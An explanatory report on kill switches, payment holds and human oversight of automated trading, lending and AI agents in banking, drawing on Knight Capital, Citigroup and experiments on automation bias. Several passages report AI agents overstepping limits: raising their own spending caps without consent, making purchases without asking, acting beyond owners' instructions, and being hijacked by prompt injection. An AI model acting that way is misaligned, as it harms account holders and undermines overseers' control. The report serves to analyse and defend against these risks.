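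A stop can increase a firm's risk if it interrupts a hedge. If a firm has bought £10 million of shares and the kill switch cancels the matching sale of futures, every 1% fall in the market costs the firm £100,000.

Citigroup's London trading business made a loss of this kind in May 2018, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the two trades would have cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders for being too large, but staff did not notice the rejected sale until later. They divided the purchase in two and sent an order for two million shares with no price limit before the market closed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the bank lost $2.7 million.

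To remove an unwanted position, traders have to choose between selling quickly, which pushes the price down, and selling slowly, which leaves the firm exposed for longer. Suppose a firm holds $100 million of a share, and selling it evenly over an hour would lower the price enough to cost $1 million. If this cost falls in proportion to the time taken, selling over four hours would cost only $250,000. But the price will also move for other reasons. If it typically moves 0.5% in an hour, and Q is the position, σ the typical hourly move and T the number of hours, then:

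typical gain or loss from other price moves = Qσ√(T/3)

Dividing by 3 accounts for the position shrinking as the firm sells. The result is about $290,000 for one hour and $580,000 for four. A well-funded firm might accept the larger risk to save $750,000, but a firm that could go bankrupt from a further loss may have to sell at once.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges. Knight set out to update the software on the system's eight servers before a new programme for small investors began at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a colleague to check the work.

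The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test Power Peg again. The new software reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. When orders with this setting reached the eighth server, they activated Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was complete.

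The first signs were 97 e-mails that Knight's computers sent to staff starting at 8:01 am, an hour and a half before the market opened. The e-mails mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When trading began at 9:30, the server started sending orders continuously. Senior staff soon saw a large position building up in an account that held unmatched trades. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The monitoring screen did not show limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell which system was at fault.

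Knight had no procedure for such an emergency, so its technology staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They suspected the new software and removed it from the seven servers that had been working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, and the errors multiplied.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the system had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and was short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong price.

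Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute. At this pace, an automatic stop at the account's $2 million limit would have triggered within about a second. That limit might have caused needless stops on busy days, but even a $100 million limit would have triggered in about 40 seconds. The SEC also pointed to a simpler check that Knight lacked: comparing the orders leaving the system with those that had entered it.

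An earlier error could have prompted Knight to look for such gaps. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send faulty orders. It later paid $12 million to settle the first case under Rule 15c3-5 (SEC, 2013).

### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

Citigroup had far more controls than Knight, and some of them worked. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a timeline of what happened after a trader in London tried to sell a $58 million basket of European shares on a UK public holiday.

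| Time | What happened | Value of the orders |
|---|---|---|
| 08:54 | The trader typed 58 million into the field for quantity instead of the one for value | $444 billion |
| 08:56 | Hard blocks cancelled 58 of the 349 orders, and the trader overrode the other warnings | $196 billion left |
| 08:56:40 | After rejecting seven more orders, the trading system began to sell | $189 billion |
| Until 09:10 | Automatic controls suspended 242 orders after they had begun | About $25 billion still active |
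| 09:07 | The trader noticed an unexpected position on a risk screen | |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancelled everything | $1.4 billion sold |
| 09:31 | A monitoring team raised the problem by e-mail | |

The trader had checked the size of the basket before sending it. But a data feed was down and the software used −1 in place of the price, so the field the trader looked at showed −58,000,000, which was close enough to the expected number.

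The software then listed 711 warnings in a single window, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with one click. The warning about the basket's total value should have been the most useful, but because of the missing data it showed only that the software could not find the value. The trader then clicked OK in a final window that showed the total of about $196 billion.

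Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each order in the basket but not to the basket as a whole. Each order could be worth up to $2 billion, so 349 orders could add up to almost $700 billion without being blocked. The bank's New York desk had used a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have prevented the incident. The bank had also loosened an automatic control that suspended an order when the share's price moved too far, raising the threshold from 5% to 15% when markets became volatile in March 2020. Nobody reviewed the change until after the incident.

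The monitoring failed as well. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts in six seconds. Its staff saw European shares falling and phoned other desks to find out why, without realising that their own bank was selling. The PRA found that another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that Citigroup had tested each system separately but never followed a trade from one system to the next.

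The bank sold 24 times what the trader had intended, but less than 1% of the $189 billion that reached its trading system. The sales stayed this small mainly because the chosen algorithm spread them over the whole day, which gave the trader time to discover the mistake. Cancelling the orders then took three and a half minutes, during which the bank probably sold another $350 million or so, judging by its average rate.

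One European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million. The bank added a $4 billion limit on baskets within two weeks. The fall in Nordic markets that day led ESMA and national regulators to review firms' pre-trade controls, and that review resulted in the 2026 briefing.

### What changes with AI agents

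A fixed algorithm usually sends its orders through one connection, so a firm can stop it by blocking that connection. An AI agent, however, may have logins for two brokers, a bank account and an e-mail system. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* argues that firms also need to be able to withdraw an agent's logins, block its tools and freeze its task queue.

Switching off only the model would leave its earlier instructions in place. Suppose an agent sells shares at 10:00, schedules a transfer of the proceeds for 10:05 and asks a second agent to buy bonds. If staff switch off the first agent's model at 10:02, the bank still makes the transfer and the second agent still buys the bonds. Backup systems can also keep an agent running. If a firm runs copies of an agent in several data centres and shuts one down, another may take over automatically.

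Testing also tells a firm less about an agent, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. If an agent makes no serious error in n independent tests, its true error rate p could still be as high as the value that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is about 3/n, the highest error rate at which all n tests would still pass 5% of the time. After 1,000 tests without an error, the true rate could therefore be as high as 0.3%, or 30 errors a day for an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a day. It could be higher still if live markets differ from the tests. The agent's variability also makes faults harder to diagnose, since an agent that made a bad trade may act correctly when engineers repeat the conditions.

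A firm that rents its model from an outside supplier cannot inspect it fully and may not control when it changes. ESMA expects contracts to let the firm suspend outsourced trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent. The supplier can also stop the model against the firm's wishes, for example through an outage, leaving the firm's open orders and positions in place.

ESMA asks firms to consider AI in the yearly review that RTS 6 requires, and to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It says firms should account for the risks of signals from reinforcement learning or generative AI when they set pre-trade limits. ESMA does not propose separate rules for AI. It also notes that the AI Act's high-risk list, which leaves out algorithmic trading, is open to review every year.

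A firm can cap an agent's orders without understanding its reasoning, provided the cap sits outside the model. Published designs often lack such a cap. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents based on language models. None described a way to halt trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven came with code, none of which enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The designs are research prototypes without the software to place real orders, so a firm that used one would have to build that software and could add limits there.

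Wang and Saxena also tested what happens without those limits. Three current language models each sold their whole position after reading one fake headline, and did the same after reading the hoax press release that cut the market value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then simulated a market with 400 agents that behaved like these models. A single fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a second experiment without fake news, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Both effects disappeared when the researchers added hard loss limits outside the model and a halt that bypassed it. The simulated agents made decisions in the same way and sold everything in one order, so real agents with more varied instructions might do less damage.

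Some firms may not have even a basic kill switch. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked either kill switches for their AI models or procedures for reporting failures. The survey covered banks' AI in general, so the figure for trading systems could be quite different.

### Retail trading agents

Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, argues that in the near term, agents will most plausibly be used under human supervision and within tight limits. This fits the caution of the large trading houses. Retail brokers have moved faster. Robinhood, a US broker popular with small investors, reported more than 150,000 accounts for trading with AI agents by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. The figure does not show how much money the agents manage or how many of their trades customers approve first.

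The customer can stop an agent by withdrawing its access to the account and cancelling its open orders. But few customers watch their accounts all day, and many use an agent so that they do not have to. The model's supplier can cut off the service but cannot cancel orders at the broker.

The broker is better placed to act because every order passes through its systems. Under Rule 15c3-5, it must already block erroneous orders and those that exceed the customer's financial limit, whether a person or an agent sends them. In the EU, a broker is solely responsible for clients that have direct electronic access and are not investment firms. Whether this responsibility covers a small investor's agent depends on how the broker connects the agent to the market.

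In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent 13 questions about AI trading agents to SEC Chair Paul Atkins. They asked about "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior" among agents that trade through registered brokers, as Wang and Saxena report.

A broker's existing limits could easily miss such behaviour. If 10,000 customers' agents each sell $3,000 of the same share within a minute, they sell $30 million in total. Each order is small, sensibly priced and backed by shares the customer owns, so it would probably pass every check. The broker could add a limit on how much of one share its customers' agents may together sell in a minute. This would delay some customers who had good reason to sell, and it would not cover agents at other brokers.

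## Intervention in lending, payments and deposits

Outside trading, a person who overrides an automated system usually changes the outcome of one customer's transaction, such as a loan, a payment or a withdrawal. A loan can often wait for a review when a trade cannot. But errors are harder to notice, because they are spread across thousands of customers and no market price moves in response.

### From a score to a loan decision

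A lender's model estimates the chance that an applicant will fail to repay and turns it into a score. Suppose a lender automatically approves applicants who score 700 or more, refuses those who score below 600, and refers the rest to an underwriter, an employee who decides on loans.

The cut-offs depend on what the lender gains or loses. Let d be the probability of default, G the profit on a repaid loan and B the loss on an unpaid one. Approving the loan is profitable on average when:

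(1 − d)G > dB, or d < G/(G + B)

Suppose a lender earns £600 on a loan that is repaid and loses £5,400 on one that defaults. It breaks even at a default probability of 10%. At 2%, an approval earns £480 on average, and a review is unlikely to change the decision. At 9%, it earns only £60, and a single payslip could change the decision. Lenders therefore refer applicants near the break-even point for review.

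Staff can override the model in either direction. A low-side override approves someone the model would refuse, such as a nurse newly arrived from abroad with a permanent job but no local credit history. A high-side override refuses someone the model would approve, perhaps because the payslips look forged. Lenders commonly make the employee record a reason from a fixed list, and a senior colleague may have to sign off on large low-side overrides.

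Banks track how often staff override credit scores. Suppose 6,000 applicants score above the upper cut-off and 2,500 below the lower one. If staff refuse 120 of the high scorers and approve 200 of the low scorers, the high-side override rate is 2% and the low-side rate is 8%. Decisions on referred applicants do not count as overrides, because the lender had already left those to the underwriter.

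The rates do not show whether staff judged well, but for low-side overrides the lender can check by tracking who repays. If 5% of these borrowers default, staff are finding good customers whom the model misses, but if 20% do, the overrides are losing money. The lender cannot check high-side overrides this way, because refused applicants have no loan to repay. Lenders also need to compare rates across branches, employees and groups of customers, since discretion can allow favouritism or discrimination.

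Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI systems for credit can be black boxes that are hard to audit, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). An underwriter who sees only a score of 580 cannot tell whether it reflects a real warning sign or just the lack of the applicant's foreign records.

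US supervisors leave much of the remedy to the bank. Moore & Van Allen's *Five Takeaways From The Clearing House Annual Conference* (2026) gives the example of a new lending programme with weak controls. Examiners may first record only an observation, then make a formal demand if the bank does not fix the problem.

### Why pausing a lending model comes late

Suppose a data supplier changes a file format, and a lender's model starts to misread some applicants' incomes. The lender decides 2,000 applications a day and, because of the error, wrongly refuses 5% of them, or 100 people a day. If the lender finds out from complaints after 30 days, it has already wrongly refused 3,000 people. Pausing the model protects later applicants, but the lender still has to find the 3,000, score them again and invite them back. Some will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

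Wrong approvals are harder to reverse, because the lender has signed the contracts and paid out the money. They also take longer to find, since borrowers may keep up their payments for months before they default.

Underwriters are unlikely to catch such an error, because they never see the automatic refusals. The lender can catch it by monitoring its overall approval rate. If it normally approves 60% of applicants, chance alone moves the daily rate by about one percentage point, so a drop to 55% would stand out on the first day. An error that affected only four applicants a day would not stand out unless the lender tracked their group separately.

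Pausing an AI system that decides loan applications also delays applicants. If a manual review takes half an hour, a lender that receives 2,000 applications a day would need 125 underwriters to review them. Few lenders have that many to spare, so most applicants would have to wait.

When a fault lies with a shared supplier, a pause by one lender does little. In spring 2022, a coding error at Equifax, a US credit bureau, sent lenders wrong scores for about three weeks. Equifax said that the scores of fewer than 300,000 consumers shifted by 25 points or more. If one lender refused an applicant because of such an error, a second lender could do the same, and its refusal would look like independent confirmation of the first. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* includes credit risk assessment among the uses of AI that matter more for financial stability.

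### Caps, delays, confirmation and revoked access

A cap on payments limits how much can be lost before anyone notices a problem. If an agent can pay out at most £200 a day and its owner checks the account weekly, a fault costs at most £1,400. The bank has to enforce the cap itself so that the agent can't change it. BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten?* reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on digital wallets without a person's consent.

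A delay gives people time to cancel a payment they could not recover later. UK banks may hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. AI agents add a new reason for such holds because criminals can use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or e-mail that the agent reads. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* reports a warning from the Bank Policy Institute, a US industry group, that one successful attack could empty an account. If the bank held an agent's first payment to any new recipient for four hours and alerted the customer, the customer could stop the theft. The rule would also delay legitimate first payments, including urgent ones.

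Confirmation by the customer can prevent the loss completely if the agent cannot confirm on the customer's behalf. An agent that can read its owner's text messages can also enter the code the bank sends. Asking the agent to check with its owner is not enough either. Denton's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* describes how a *Washington Post* journalist found that OpenAI's Operator agent had spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking first. A safer design sends the confirmation request through the bank's app and shows the amount and recipient from the bank's records.

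A bank can cut off an AI agent without locking out the customer if the agent has its own digital key, which either the bank or the customer can cancel. The bank can also issue a key that lets the agent read balances but not move money. If the customer has instead shared a password, the agent looks like the customer to the bank, and blocking the login shuts out both.

### The restrictions on outside agents

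In October 2026, several large US financial institutions restricted outside companies' AI agents from accessing customer accounts. Some customers had given agents their usernames and passwords, and some agents had reportedly tried to do more than their owners asked, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. The restrictions differ, according to two IBTimes UK articles, *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* and *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*.

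| Institution | Restriction | Further detail |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks outside agents from its platforms | Said it had seen no rogue agents there |
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks agents that use customers' passwords | Updating its terms on liability and automated access |
| Citi | Bars outside agents from logging in or making transactions | Allows read-only access through approved providers |
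| Bank of America | Limits agents' access to deposits | Wants a person to authorise money leaving an account |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Plans connections for balances and research, but not transfers |

There is little evidence of harm. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. IBTimes UK reported that Schwab's chief executive put the number of blocked attempts by major agents at only "tens and twenties" a week. According to Infobae, Barr also said that large banks were reporting such attempts, but he named no banks and gave no figures.

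Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out. Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools* points out that agents could move idle cash into accounts that pay more, which would cost banks a cheap source of funding. A block can therefore protect customers from theft while keeping them from earning more on their savings. UK banks have been more open to agents. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters in December 2025 that they were working with the FCA to prepare trials of agents for retail customers.

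### Barr's warning about bank runs

A bank lends out most of what its customers deposit and keeps only part in liquid assets, meaning cash and investments it can sell quickly. In a bank run, many customers withdraw at once because they fear the bank will fail, and their withdrawals can cause it to fail.

In a speech in Milan on 16 November 2026, Barr said that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer authorised an agent's actions, and that even legitimate agents could speed up runs and overwhelm existing safeguards, CNA reported. Until now, a customer had to order each transfer, but an agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move deposits immediately. If many customers used similar agents, Barr said, a run could develop in minutes, before banks could raise cash or regulators could step in.

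The run on Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank that served technology companies, shows how fast a run could be before AI agents. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced a large loss on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. The next day, customers withdrew about $42 billion, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed it that morning. A panel summarised in Digital Watch's *New Era for Finance* said the run took one to two days, compared with two to three weeks for earlier runs. BTC-ECHO attributes much of the speed to smartphone banking and social media.

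The bank's customers were unusually likely to run. More than 90% of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and many customers took advice from the same few investors. A bank with mostly insured household savings would probably have lost deposits more slowly.

A simple calculation shows what more speed would do. If a bank holds liquid assets worth a share A of its deposits, and customers withdraw a share w of the original deposits each hour, the assets last A/w hours. With A at 20%:

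| Withdrawals an hour | Time until liquid assets run out |
|---|---|
| 2% of deposits | 10 hours |
| 2.5%, about the pace at Silicon Valley Bank if spread over ten hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 2 hours |
| 60% | 20 minutes |

Suppose the bank needs six hours to arrange an emergency loan from the central bank. If depositors withdraw 2% of its deposits an hour, it has lost 12% by then and still has cash, but at 10% an hour it runs out after two hours. If it has already pledged enough assets to borrow another 30% of its deposits immediately, it lasts five hours at the faster pace.

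Deposit insurance deters only some of these withdrawals. A fully insured customer has little reason to leave a failing bank, but an agent looking for a higher interest rate would move the money anyway. The bank could keep the money by matching the rate, but an extra percentage point on £10 billion of deposits costs £100 million a year.

Runs of this kind need far more agents than banks see now. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports that technical hurdles and customers' inertia make it unlikely that an agent such as Meta's Muse will soon sweep up consumers' deposits. The small number of agents Schwab has blocked supports this. But inertia protects a bank only until customers delegate the management of their savings to agents, which do not put off moving money as their owners might. The Mills Review for the FCA found that one in five UK adults were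 already open to letting AI make decisions for them, and that £300 billion sat in low-interest accounts. Being open to AI decisions is very different from giving an agent control of one's savings, so these figures are better evidence of the potential for such movements than of their likely size.

The size of an outflow matters as much as its speed. If agents controlled 15% of a bank's deposits and moved all of it out within ten minutes, liquid assets equal to 20% of deposits would still cover the withdrawals. The bank's survival would then depend on whether its other customers heard about the outflow and withdrew their money too.

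Barr called for strict authentication, technical limits on what AI agents can do and explicit consent for each action. Requiring consent would slow agents' withdrawals to the pace of people tapping a screen. However, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew a quarter of its deposits in a day without agents, so consent alone would not stop a run.

### Why freezing withdrawals can spread alarm

A freeze on withdrawals keeps the remaining cash in the bank, but it can start runs at other banks. A company that cannot reach the money it needs for Friday's wages may withdraw the same amount from a second bank, which then loses deposits even though nothing was wrong there. Customers of similar banks may also take the freeze as a sign that theirs could be next. AI agents that monitor for instability could react to the news within seconds.

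A run can start earlier if customers expect a freeze. If they believe that a bank will stop withdrawals once it has lost 15% of its deposits, each has a reason to withdraw before then. Investors in the ECB's simulated fund faced a similar incentive, because those who stayed earned less when others redeemed.

Two days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, regulators closed Signature Bank in New York, which had also suffered heavy withdrawals. The US government then guaranteed all deposits at both banks. Unlike a freeze, a guarantee lets customers withdraw their money but gives them less reason to.

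A limit that applies only to agents, and that customers know about in advance, might cause less alarm. Suppose agents control 60% of a bank's deposits and each may move at most a tenth of its owner's balance a day. Agents could then withdraw no more than 6% of deposits a day, and liquid assets equal to 20% of deposits would last over three days. Customers could still log in and move the rest themselves, so the limit would slow a rush for better interest rates but do much less against a run by frightened people.

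### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee identified unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong, according to Business Quarter. To answer them in a given case, a bank must establish which system started the payment, whom it represented and what authority it had.

Liability for an AI agent's transfers is harder to settle when the customer has shared a password with it. US rules generally require banks to refund unauthorised transfers, but not those made by someone the customer gave access to, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop that person's transfers. It is unclear how this applies to software that exceeds its instructions. FedScoop reports that some institutions hold customers responsible if they give agents access to their accounts. Treasury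 Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that AI developers should be liable for what they build. In November, Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior Treasury post, declined to say who should pay for a rogue agent's transfer.

Liability also affects how hard each party tries to prevent errors. Banks have less reason to build holds and confirmations if customers bear every loss, but if the banks bear every loss, they have a strong reason to block all agents, including useful ones.

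### Governing agents through the payment system

Peter Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments operations division, proposes using the payment system to control AI agents in a post on the Bank's staff blog. The proposal is not Bank policy. He points out that an agent running on many computers in several countries may have no single off-switch, but most payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already monitor and block transactions under rules against money laundering.

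Authorities could require owners to register any wallet an agent controls and could limit its payments by value, number or purpose. Banks would flag unusual activity for review and manage agents' connections more tightly. In high-risk situations, authorities could use powers prepared in advance to cut agents off, which Denton describes as a de facto kill switch. People would keep their ordinary access to money, and authorities could relax the limits if fears about agents proved exaggerated.

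Registration would not catch an agent that logs in with its owner's password, so banks would still have to detect those agents themselves. Agents could also use cryptocurrencies, though Denton replies that most economic activity still runs through regulated finance and that agents would need to convert their holdings into ordinary money. That argument is weaker if agents can buy what they need without converting. According to BTC-ECHO, AI systems have already triggered more than 138 million transactions through a payment protocol from the crypto exchange Coinbase, mostly tiny purchases of computing power or access to AI models.

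Denton leaves open who should hold these powers. He suggests that a central bank could control those that affect financial stability, while consumer regulators oversee registration, or that a new authority could do both. Cutting agents off during a run would, like a freeze, show everyone that a bank was in trouble. It would also stop agents from paying rent and bills. A limit by purpose would be less disruptive, because it could let those payments through while slowing transfers to savings accounts at other banks.

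## Whether human supervisors notice and act in time

Kill switches, payment holds and referrals to an underwriter depend on a person using them correctly and soon enough. The experiments below are mostly about lending and investment advice, where people have minutes to decide. Accidents such as those at Knight Capital and Citigroup are more informative about trading systems that can lose money every second.

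### The four steps of an override

To override a system in time, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to step in, and act before most of the loss has happened. Let n, u, d and a be the chances of succeeding at each step, given success at the earlier ones. Then:

chance of a timely override = n × u × d × a

If a human supervisor has a 90% chance of success at each of four steps, they succeed overall about 66% of the time. If they notice only half of all faults and the other chances stay at 90%, they succeed about 36% of the time, and even a perfect kill switch would raise this only to about 40%. A firm can therefore gain the most by improving its weakest step.

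Whether human supervisors notice and act in time varies from case to case. Citigroup's trader took about ten minutes to notice the unintended sales and three and a half minutes to cancel them. Knight's staff saw the growing position early but could not work out which system was causing it.

### Noticing a problem

Automation bias, or over-reliance on machines, can stop people from noticing a fault. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that check software for security flaws, summarises earlier research on two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's incorrect advice.

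*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) recounts a 2010 review of research from aviation, medicine and the military, in which psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey traced automation bias to limited attention. A supervisor with several screens to watch tends to look less often at the one that has never shown a problem. Much of this research predates modern AI, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias with AI tools too. The strength of the bias seems to depend on the task, the design of the screen, and whether people have to answer for their decisions.

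Frequent alerts create a different problem, alert fatigue, in which people stop investigating alerts properly because most are false. Suppose a trading desk receives 300 alerts a day, three of which signal real faults. Staff have five hours a day to investigate them, and a proper investigation takes five minutes, so they can investigate 60. If they pick those 60 at random, they will find a fifth of the real faults on average. If they look at all 300, they have one minute for each. Someone who dismisses every alert unread is right 99% of the time, so the habit is hard to break.

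### Understanding what is wrong

A person who looks at a faulty output may still accept it. Johannes Walter's 2023 policy brief on the EU's AI Act cites a 2022 online experiment in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm. The brief concludes that firms should rely on human oversight only where they have shown that it prevents harm. The experiment predates the wide use of language models, which add to the difficulty because their fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

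*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI advice changes people's financial choices. The researchers asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among 11 products. They then randomly gave each participant one of two fixed AI recommendations, aggressive or conservative, and let them revise their choice. Because the assignment was random, any systematic difference between the two groups' final portfolios came from the advice.

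About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into the final portfolios. For example, if the aggressive recommendation had put 40 percentage points more into shares than the other, the portfolios would have ended up about 15 points apart. Four in five participants changed their portfolios, and nearly all who did moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. People who adjust halfway towards a faulty recommendation still take on half of its error. But the participants were savers choosing with hypothetical money, and neither recommendation contained a deliberate mistake for them to find.

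Supervisors can also lose the skill to recognise an error. A trader who has not executed a large order by hand for three years may no longer know what a normal one looks like. People may not notice this loss in themselves. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent work on language models in office tasks, in which people given fluent assistance felt they understood a great deal but learned the least.

A whole firm can lose skills in the same way. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that let AI decide all its loans from 2021 to mid-2023. When the lender brought back human judgement, it used newly hired loan officers, not the ones who had made its decisions before 2021.

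After a loss, it can be hard to establish whether automation bias caused it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that expert testimony is currently the only viable way to prove the bias. In questions of fairness, there may be no agreed correct decision to compare with the supervisor's.

### Deciding to stop a profitable system

A supervisor who understands the problem may still hesitate, because the personal costs of stopping differ from the firm's. In the earlier example of the stopping rule, the firm should stop its system once the chance of a fault reaches about 4%. Suppose a needless stop would cost the supervisor £5,000 of bonus, while letting a faulty system run would cost them £20,000, since colleagues would share the blame. The supervisor would then stop the system only once the chance of a fault reached 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. If the chance is between 4% and 20%, the firm would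 want the system stopped, but the supervisor would leave it running.

Profit makes supervisors more reluctant to intervene. If a supervisor stops a system that earns $100,000 a day, the firm can see the earnings it gave up but not any loss it avoided. A good record can also be falsely reassuring, because a system that develops a serious fault on one trading day in 1,000 has a 78% chance of getting through a year of 250 trading days without one.

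Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake and override a system that is right. Researchers use the term "algorithm aversion" for the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. Training staff to be more suspicious of AI could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion, so a firm has to count both kinds of error.

### Bankers and a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment with professionals to test whether human oversight prevents discrimination when AI advises on loans and jobs. It found both problems, as reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

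The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending task, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. In the hiring task, applicants added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers trained AI models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" models did not.

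In the summer of 2023, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's grades. Bankers earned the amount that one of their chosen applicants had returned. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

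Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They did not follow either closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Most would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

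Even this weak influence changed who got the loans and jobs. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce nationality bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

The bankers also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, since it predicted repayment more accurately (92%, against 85% for the fair one). These figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on separate data. Only a few euros were at stake, and participants had no employer to answer to. An employer might affect such decisions, since 13 of the professionals, in follow-up interviews and workshops, put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance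 on when to override AI and said they rarely learned whether a decision had turned out well.

### Where discretion helps lenders

A field experiment from the winter of 2018–19 found that human discretion can reduce defaults on trade credit, in which a supplier lets a business customer pay later. The suppliers used an online platform whose neural network scored their customers and recommended a credit limit for each. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) randomly gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider to raise or lower the recommended limit.

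Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more at lenders with the slider than at the others. Most of the benefit came from private companies without social media accounts, about which the model had little information. One lender's notes recorded that a customer, grateful for generous terms, had promised to pay eventually. For public companies and for private ones with social media accounts, the extra discretion made no detectable difference.

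Discretion made payment worse among customers that several suppliers were competing for. Orders rose much more at lenders with the slider, so some lenders may have knowingly accepted a greater risk of late payment to win sales. A model that predicts only repayment cannot account for this trade-off. An outside reviewer who saw only the overrides and the late payments would probably have called the overrides mistakes.

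The experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, because those without the slider could often depart from the recommendations too. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes chance findings about particular groups of borrowers more likely. Costello also sat on the platform's advisory board.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes a later experiment at a top-ten car lender, comparing human underwriters with an algorithm that replaced them. The algorithm produced 10.2% higher loan profits and 6.8% lower default rates. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

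This complicates the common practice of sending difficult applications to a person. The two experiments are compatible if people improve decisions by knowing something the model does not. For example, an underwriter who learns of a nurse's foreign credit history can make a better decision on her loan. An applicant with six existing debts and an irregular income is also a difficult case, but if all the facts are already in the file, an underwriter may only weigh them less consistently than the model does.

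Chen and colleagues provide newer evidence from the Chinese lender, whose AI uses over 20,000 variables and, in some cases, language models. The AI recommends whether to approve a loan and on what terms. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about half an hour and makes the final decision.

On loans approved in 2024, the officers' changes lowered profit by an average of about 0.5% of the amount lent, or 1,500 yuan on a loan of 300,000 yuan. The changes raised profit on 52% of the loans, so the total losses on the rest must have exceeded those gains. Officers added more value when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether the applicant's family would help or why the business was being sued.

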